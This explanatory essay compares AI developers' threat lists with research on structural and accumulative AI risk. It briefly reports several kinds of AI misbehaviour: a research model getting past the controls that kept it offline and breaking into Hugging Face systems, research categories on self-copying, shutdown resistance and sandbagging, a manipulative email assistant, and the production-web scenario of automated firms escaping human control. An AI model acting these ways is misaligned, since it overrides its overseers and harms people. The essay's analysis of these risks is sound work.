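# What lists of AI threats miss, according to structural and accumulative risk thinkers

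## How threat lists work and what they contain today

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems manage the dangers mainly by listing them. A typical safety document names a few threats, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and gives each a description, a test and a safeguard. This is a threat list, or enumerated threat model. Since 2019, several researchers have argued that such lists tend to leave out some of the gravest harms from AI, because no single model, user or event would cause those harms.

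Most entries on the lists are misuse risks or accident risks. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are those where they intend harm, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Work on accidents is often called alignment, a term for how far an AI system does what people want. Some writers also apply the term to institutions such as markets and states. The worst outcome on the lists is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

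The format is recent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its first list in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not have the protections ready before reaching the next level. Company frameworks like this one then became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

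### One entry from start to finish

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the list OpenAI uses to decide when a model needs extra protection. Its entry on biological and chemical weapons begins with a harm: more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents. This could happen if a model were capable enough to give someone with basic technical training the expertise they normally lack to make such a weapon.

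A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI sets two. A model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, AI models released since then don't raise it. A model reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole process without a person if connected to the right equipment.

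OpenAI then tests what the model knows about five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release, and whether it can work with outside tools, for example to order materials online. The tests use a version that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined adversary could get out of the model. OpenAI compares the scores from automated tests with a level it has set in advance. Where doubt remains, experts question the model by hand or outside groups run laboratory studies. Even so, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

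The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, or give access only to people it trusts. Staff must say how they will measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. Senior management makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

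OpenAI has since given its first Critical rating, the top level, to its Astra model, in the cybersecurity category. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards.

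### What the lists contain now

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four entries. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the other covers models that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Another entry covers misaligned AI systems, whose behaviour departs from what people want, when they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It applies only to systems that organisations rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, so whether a system meets this threshold depends partly on how people use it. The remaining entry covers AI that automates research.

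Anthropic describes the threat in that research entry broadly, as AI that speeds up work in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons so much that it endangers international security or upsets the global balance of power. For now its evaluations cover only AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess. Under the current wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace and automation is a plausible reason. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

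The policy leaves some room for threats outside the four. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must cover at least the listed threats and explain how Anthropic chose the ones it assessed. The policy itself sets no criteria for adding a new threat.

The list has no entry for competition between developers either, though competition has reshaped the policy. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

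OpenAI's framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about how a danger gets onto the list. It must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
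- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed before frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Dangers that don't meet the criteria can become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies and may promote later. The five current categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use.

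OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company still forbids people to use its products for political manipulation and still investigates influence operations, but its decision to release a model no longer depends on a persuasion threshold. The criteria excluded a harm that OpenAI itself regards as a real problem, for a reason close to the one critics of threat lists give for worrying about such harms.

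OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead arranges safeguards by the stage of a model's life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. When its own staff use a model for real work, it leans more on alignment and on classifiers, programs that screen requests for danger. After public release, it adds investigations of users, which again look for named threats: cyber misuse, biological misuse, illicit copying of the model, and misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI also investigates any safeguard that fails, whether or not harm followed, which gives it one way to notice unlisted problems.

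In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covered a similar risk under "Undermining Safeguards", a research category with no capability threshold of its own. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its rules for training, testing and release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules as a whole.

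### What counts as one harm

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is a separate document written with regulators in mind. It sets out how the company's practices line up with legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). According to a news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "from a single incident".

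The definition's single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across many incidents. If an AI product contributes to 500 deaths, each in a separate incident, none of them count, even though the total is ten times the number in the definition. A billion dollars of fraud in small amounts would not count either.

The companies' own definitions are looser. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which it takes to include "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's definition of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework has no single-incident clause, so losses could in principle add up across many events. But a slow harm would have difficulty meeting the framework's other criteria. Because people do not feel it at once, it could qualify only as irremediable, which is hard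 to establish while there is still time to act. There would also have to be a test, run on a model, that closely tracked the harm.

Databases of past harm can have the same gap. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads reports of AI incidents and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, using a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that because the scale rates individual incidents, it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Nobody files an incident report when a firm decides not to hire. A low count in such a database is therefore weak evidence that slow harms are small.

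The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maintains a list that includes diffuse harms, the *AI Risk Repository*. It gathers more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains, including power centralization, competitive dynamics, loss of human agency and governance failure. But the repository is a catalogue and sets no thresholds or required safeguards. Naming a diffuse harm is easier than deciding what a model must score before its developer may release it.

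### The practical case for lists

A company can test a model before release, change it, and test it again, but it cannot compare the same society with and without the model to see whether employment or public trust held up. On misuse, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the developers' safeguards, and their testing of those safeguards, determine whether people can turn an AI system to cyberattacks or bioweapons. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in this method of testing, but it is hard to see how he could be wrong about this.

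A company can also take responsibility for a named threat and set a measurable goal for addressing it. In February 2026, Anthropic set such a goal for its protections against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, its internal methods for finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic assessed its own work, but outsiders can see what it promised and by when. Nothing comparable exists for, say, the effect of chatbots on elections.

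A narrow list also allows deeper analysis. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned AI runs to about sixty pages and breaks the argument into numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling for that threat is sufficient. The policy does not require Anthropic to defend a similar claim about the whole list. The list does change, however. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and has added a threshold for AI research and another for advanced weapons development.

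Google DeepMind gives the missing harms their own category. It divides the risks of artificial general intelligence into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates its technical work on misuse and misalignment. Structural risks arise from the incentives and environment in which people act, and changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce them. The focus on misuse and misalignment therefore makes sense for a developer whose only tools are retraining a model, restricting access to it and watching its users. Each of these changes one actor's behaviour, so the developer can do little about a structural risk, however serious it is.

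Four works deal with this broader kind of harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published the earliest in 2019, followed by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in 2023, Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2024, and Jan Kulveit and co-authors in 2025.

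## Harms that come from incentives or from many actors at once

People who think about AI risk in terms of misuse and accidents look for a person who misused a system or a component that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this approach identifies only the last step in a causal chain. Policymakers who look only at that step choose remedies that address it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the people at fault. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

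Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause the war because train schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This left little room for caution, even among leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

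### Would changing one agent help?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe decide when to look further back than the immediate cause of a harm by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent had behaved differently. If a terrorist loses access to a weapon, or a careless engineer becomes careful, the danger may fall a great deal. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) later used nearly the same test to define structural risks.

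Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to contain its own risks regardless of what its rivals did. The argument that pausing alone would achieve little is plausible, but it is also convenient, because every developer can make it.

AI can create this kind of risk by changing the incentives people face. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still fire after an attack. Some of these, such as missiles on submarines, are safe because they are hard to find. Better AI for collecting and processing data might let a rival track them. A government that feared losing its weapons would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it had no wish to attack anyone. Any war that followed might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is not yet clear how plausible this scenario is. They see a similar danger in cyber operations, where stronger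 offensive tools would give states more reason to break into each other's networks early.

The situation can also shape how people build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

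The one-agent test gives an awkward result here, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim's life. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument applies better to the general level of risk than to this crash. As long as the pressure remains, other engineers will face the same choice, and some will make it the same way.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the same thinking to AI developers. They argue that, however capable their AI becomes, developers face the pressures that preceded the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Because all three cases ended in disaster, they can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid it.

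Governments can change incentives within a country through regulation and liability law, if regulators have the money and expertise, but no authority stands above competing countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Military planners may know a weapon is prone to accidents and still feel they need it.

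Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to complement the accident and misuse categories rather than replace them. They would bring social scientists and historians into AI policy because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They also call for shared norms and institutions. For these to work, countries would have to agree on the problem and on limits, monitor compliance, and punish violations. Their evidence that rivals can sometimes cooperate includes the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

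### The dispute over the word "structural"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger asked people to stop using the distinction without caveats. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests something unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but he argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

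Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under Krueger's post that the words could have the opposite effect. He pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to Shah more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He feared that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

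Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, defended part of the old distinction between accident and misuse. Newcomers often assume that the danger comes from people using AI for evil, so he wanted a term for AI that does things its designers never wanted. But he agreed that the two categories don't cover everything. In his example, two countries fight a war with advanced AI systems that do what each side's generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

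Some of this disagreement is about what an English word implies. A more important question is whether structural risks form a separate group. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes and was also partly an accident. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, as Krueger does, because the categories overlap. One can still ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk.

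Clarke later thought that even this added unnecessary abstraction. When things go wrong, the cause may be malice, incompetence or incentives, and often it is "a complicated mixture of all three". It is unclear what would make one of them the main cause, which makes it hard to label cases that way. In an exchange with Clarke, Krueger suggested borrowing a scale from law that runs from intended harm, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody had reason to foresee.

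Clarke's mixture seems to describe how most disasters happen, but the one-agent test is still useful for choosing a remedy. If replacing one reckless engineer would remove most of the danger, the company should do that, but if the next engineer would face the same pressure and make the same choice, the company has to deal with the pressure. A developer would therefore have to look for structural causes under every entry already on its threat list, because adding a separate entry called "structural" wouldn't cover them.

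### Sorting harms by who is accountable

In *TASRA*, Berkeley researchers Critch and Russell (2023) instead tried to write a list of AI threats that leaves nothing out. They borrowed their method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered all possible failures. An engineer starts with the event to avoid, asks a question that divides up the ways it could happen, and then divides each answer with further questions. As long as the answers to each question cover every possibility, the endpoints do too.

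Critch and Russell start from societal-scale harm, which is harm to a whole society and includes harm to individuals once it is widespread enough. To establish accountability, they ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They classify a harm by going through these questions in order until the answer is no.

| Question about the AI's creators | Type of harm if the answer is no | Example |
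|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and crash the market |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the text leaks |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, so it learns to do that |
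| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that causes its users to create problems for each other |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization, which includes the use of AI in war. Much of what worried Krueger falls under willful indifference, in which developers know their product causes widespread harm and carry on because it makes money.

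In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. No single group was primarily accountable for the technology, so the crash is a case of diffused responsibility. If one firm had written all the algorithms and expected only to make some profitable trades, not to have a major impact on society, the same crash would count as "bigger than expected". The distinction matters because a regulator can order one firm to fix its software, but many firms need common rules for how their systems behave together. People reversed the damage in 2010, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

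Every harm has a place in the tree, but people may disagree about where some harms belong. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some can't find work and steal to meet basic needs. Police use the algorithm too, and it leads them to suspect and arrest more unemployed people, which makes the predictions look right. Critch and Russell treat this as diffused responsibility. But one group of scientists did create the algorithm, so someone else could answer yes to the first question and classify the story as "bigger than expected", which includes research prototypes that people repurpose.

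### The production web

Critch and Russell's gravest example of diffused responsibility is a story about an economy that stops serving people. In it, competing technology companies sell "management assistants" that analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly, and it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and sometimes chief executives. One company develops a version that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant.

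Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, products become cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. But companies that keep people in important roles can't match the prices of their automated competitors. Eventually almost all companies either automate fully or close.

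Automated firms prefer to trade with each other because they can make deals faster. A group of them forms across materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing. Together they can make everything they need, so they no longer depend on outsiders. This closed loop, called the production web, still sells cheap goods to the rest of the world. Each firm pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human business leaders.

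The web then becomes harmful, but so gradually that people struggle to organise against it. Auditors can't find records they understand. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. The firms don't need people as workers or customers, so they have no economic incentive to protect them, an idea that Kulveit and co-authors later extended to institutions in general. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best case, people shut the web down and live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst case, they go to war with the automated companies or die out.

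The story doesn't depend on any particular company. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had already told it in three versions. In one, firms automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. People lose control in all three because competition rewards those that automate and eliminates the rest. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it tends to continue no matter which agents carry out the steps. He sees Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk as a similar idea, but thinks they pay too little attention to the feedback that keeps such a process going.

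Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco companies, which have been very hard to regulate, as evidence that people can lose control of an industry they built. These examples are much weaker evidence that an industry could do without people altogether, since oil companies still need workers and customers.

I'm also less sure about the step where firms stop benefiting anyone.

The companies' owners are people, and software that did what they wanted would keep paying them and have reason to keep them alive. In the story, the software has learned goals that only resemble what the owners want. This is partly an ordinary misalignment problem, which threat lists already include. Competition explains why the owners keep handing over control anyway, because a board that stopped to check every decision would lose business to one that didn't.

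### Remedies and Critch's estimate

Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates food and medicines, with classification, testing and clear records. Developers might describe their systems in a standard diagram language, like the one software engineers use for IT systems. Heavy use of computing power could trigger oversight automatically. Critch and Russell warn that rules in only a few places might change where harmful algorithms operate without reducing their number.

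The comparison with food is limited, because a regulator that tests products one at a time could approve every algorithm involved in a flash crash, where the harm comes from how the algorithms interact. For this reason Critch and Russell also want one or more institutions to monitor computing activity around the world and assess whether humanity could still shut down or redirect what they call "the algorithmic economy". These institutions would need a new discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They would also need access to the computing records of rival states, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered agreements between rival states the hardest thing to achieve.

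In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The other 50 points were for "industrial dehumanization", in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede the economy to it. He thought this would most likely become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. The two outcomes don't overlap, so his figures imply that if humanity avoids the early loss of control, it still has about a 77% chance (50 in 65) of dying out in the slower way.

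Critch gives reasons for these figures but no calculation, and his reasons differ from those in the production web story, where competition is enough to cause extinction. In 2024 he expected extinction because he thought between 1% and 10% of people would knowingly tolerate it and would gain power along the way. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, who are not a representative sample of humanity. If the process needs a willing minority, those people can be held accountable, and it starts to look more like willful indifference than diffused responsibility.

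To prevent this, Critch wants to strengthen industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture and education, so that powerful businesses have an interest in keeping people alive. He co-founded a healthcare company for this purpose, so he also has a financial stake in the idea. Commenters on the post were sceptical. One asked how people could protect these industries without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that people would have to keep some power, and gave them about a 15% chance of succeeding. Another pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder problem would be agreeing that it was coming and what would stop it. This is a good reply to the worry about a willing minority, but a weaker reply to the production web, where people also oppose the outcome but agree on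 the danger too late.

### A complete list with nothing to measure

Types 2-6 in Critch and Russell's taxonomy all cover technology with identifiable creators whose intentions one can examine. Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, covers everything else, and they describe it as "a hedge against the taxonomy of Types 2-6 being non-exhaustive". This makes the list formally complete, but OpenAI could complete its own list in the same way by adding an "other" category.

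Critch and Russell acknowledge that an exhaustive list may be useless. Sorting all harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would give every harm a place but teach nobody anything. Their own category is more useful because it directs attention to interactions between systems from different makers. But to put it on a threat list, a company would need something to test and a threshold for acting. Critch and Russell provide neither, and by the category's definition, no single institution is responsible for acting.

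Safety science offers a possible starting point. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, distinguishes losses from hazards, which are conditions in a system that could lead to a loss but have not yet done so. In the production web, one hazard would be that automated firms buy most of their supplies from each other. Another would be that people could not keep essential services running if they switched those firms off. Economists and regulators could try to measure both hazards before anyone came to harm, but they would need data from across the economy, which a developer could not get by testing its own model.

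## Small harms that add up to a collapse

The production web does its damage slowly, but competition between firms drives the whole process. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, instead considers what could happen if many different AI harms, such as deepfakes, mass surveillance and job losses, weakened a society at the same time. Researchers usually treat these harms as ethical or social problems, separate from the risk of extinction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said his concerns about AI "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks enough social harms could also end in an existential catastrophe.

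Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about AI catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The usual example is an AI system told to make paperclips that kills everyone to get more resources or to avoid being switched off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

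In the decisive hypothesis, a disturbance starts with one superintelligent system. It has access to everything from factories to power grids, so its effects quickly reach all of society, and every resource it gains makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful AI systems each cause local trouble, which spreads along particular connections rather than everywhere at once. The trouble becomes catastrophic only as separate disruptions combine and leave society less able to correct itself.

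### From a local failure to a collapse

Kasirzadeh bases her argument on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. The process of collapse begins with a local disruption, such as a fault in one AI model that feeds bad data to other systems. Disruptions spread because systems depend on each other, as when the failure of one power station causes others on the grid to fail.

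She follows these effects through the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, AI might replace many mid-skilled service workers, while most of the gains go to people who can afford to adapt. In politics, governments might use AI to watch their citizens more closely. If citizens resist, governments might respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions would weaken. Military uses of AI change the balance of power between countries, which affects what technology governments pay for. A change in one area can therefore spread to the other two and feed back into the first.

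Societies normally correct many of their own mistakes. Courts overturn bad decisions, for example, and voters remove bad governments. Kasirzadeh expects this self-correction to weaken as damage builds up in several places, so that each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair. Eventually even a modest shock can make the society collapse suddenly.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

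Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a thought experiment she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilization, and Rights infringement. It is not a forecast, and she gives it no probability.

By 2040 in this scenario, AI assistants and agents manage much of daily life. Fake recordings and documents are so convincing that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private labs with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and authoritarian states monitor their citizens, who start to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global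 wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that governments struggle to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to healthcare and communication networks. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

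The trigger is an odd choice for the argument. OpenAI's threat list already covers cyberattacks, and blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier damage. To show that, Kasirzadeh would have to explain why a society with working institutions would recover from the same attack.

### A worked example

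Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but simple arithmetic shows how the mechanism could work. The following example uses made-up numbers and does not come from her paper.

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points. AI disruptions remove 8 points a year and repair restores 5, so resilience falls by 3 a year. The society survives any shock no larger than its resilience. At first it could easily survive a shock of 50, but by year 17 its resilience is down to 49 and the same shock would destroy it.

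Repair may also weaken, because the disruptions damage the courts, schools and public agencies that carry it out. If repair falls in proportion to resilience, it restores 5 points when resilience is 100 but only 2.5 when resilience is 50. In that case, the society becomes vulnerable in year 13.

| Year | Resilience if repair stays at 5 | Resilience if repair weakens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
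| 5 | 85 | 83 |
| 10 | 70 | 62 |
| 13 | 61 | 47 |
| 17 | 49 | 22 |

A regulator who looked only for shocks of 50 would miss every yearly loss of 8. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis poses this problem for threat lists, which consider dangers one at a time.

The hypothesis depends on damage outpacing repair. If repair in the example restored 8 points a year, no damage would accumulate, and the society could live with the disruptions indefinitely. Real societies often put more effort into repair after they have been hurt, which would make repair rise rather than fall as damage grows. The hypothesis is most plausible for harms that people don't notice or can't agree on, since those are the least likely to prompt repair.

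### Two objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that past civilisations were much less connected than today's. COVID-19, for example, started in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This shows that shocks can now spread very widely, but not that people could not recover from them. COVID-19 is even some evidence against Kasirzadeh's view, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. A better argument might be that earlier collapses were regional, so people elsewhere kept the knowledge and tools to rebuild, whereas a global collapse might leave no such place. She would still need to explain why the survivors could not rebuild, even over centuries.

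*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for existential risk from AI in general. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show that it could cause extinction or a permanent loss of civilisation. Researchers also have to account for the barriers that might stop a failure from escalating and the conditions that would let people survive and rebuild.

Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use, because nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it makes the model more realistic than the paperclip scenario and leads researchers to look for critical thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs.

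A complex hypothesis can be true, as she says, but the objection was that people couldn't use it. Her paper doesn't specify what level of damage would be dangerous or how likely a collapse is, and she leaves both to later work. She also sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but without probabilities there is also no reason to consider them equally plausible.

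Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to develop and test the idea. A brief search found none from 2025 or 2026. The closest result, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), simulates a group of AI agents handling one company's customer operations. A review process checks the most suspicious actions and blocks 90% of the harmful ones it checks, but its capacity is limited, so it checks a smaller share when many actions raise alarms at once. A safeguard that handles separate failures can therefore fail when they coincide, which is one small part of Kasirzadeh's mechanism. The simulation uses illustrative numbers and does not model a society losing resilience over years.

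Expert opinion also offers some support. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, names cascading failures and the erosion of resilience as dangers, and warns that cascades get worse when many systems use the same technology. This is a judgement about what could happen, and it doesn't measure how far resilience has fallen.

### Serious harm without an existential catastrophe

Roughly speaking, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that slow harms are important but doubt that they would end in an existential catastrophe. They see AI as a "normal technology", and think that if they are right, harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust deserve far more attention than sudden catastrophes. In their view, these harms arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. They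 compare this to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their shift in focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction. But they think the slow harms are unlikely to be existential, and they note that her account still relies heavily on attackers, such as those behind the cyberattack in MISTER.

In their May 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient without extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. In the worked example, this would mean raising the 5 rather than lowering the 8. They acknowledge that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their approach and a reason to take Kasirzadeh's worry seriously.

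### Why a warning may come too late

Whether the danger is decisive or accumulative also affects what would make people safe. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might prevent it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban.

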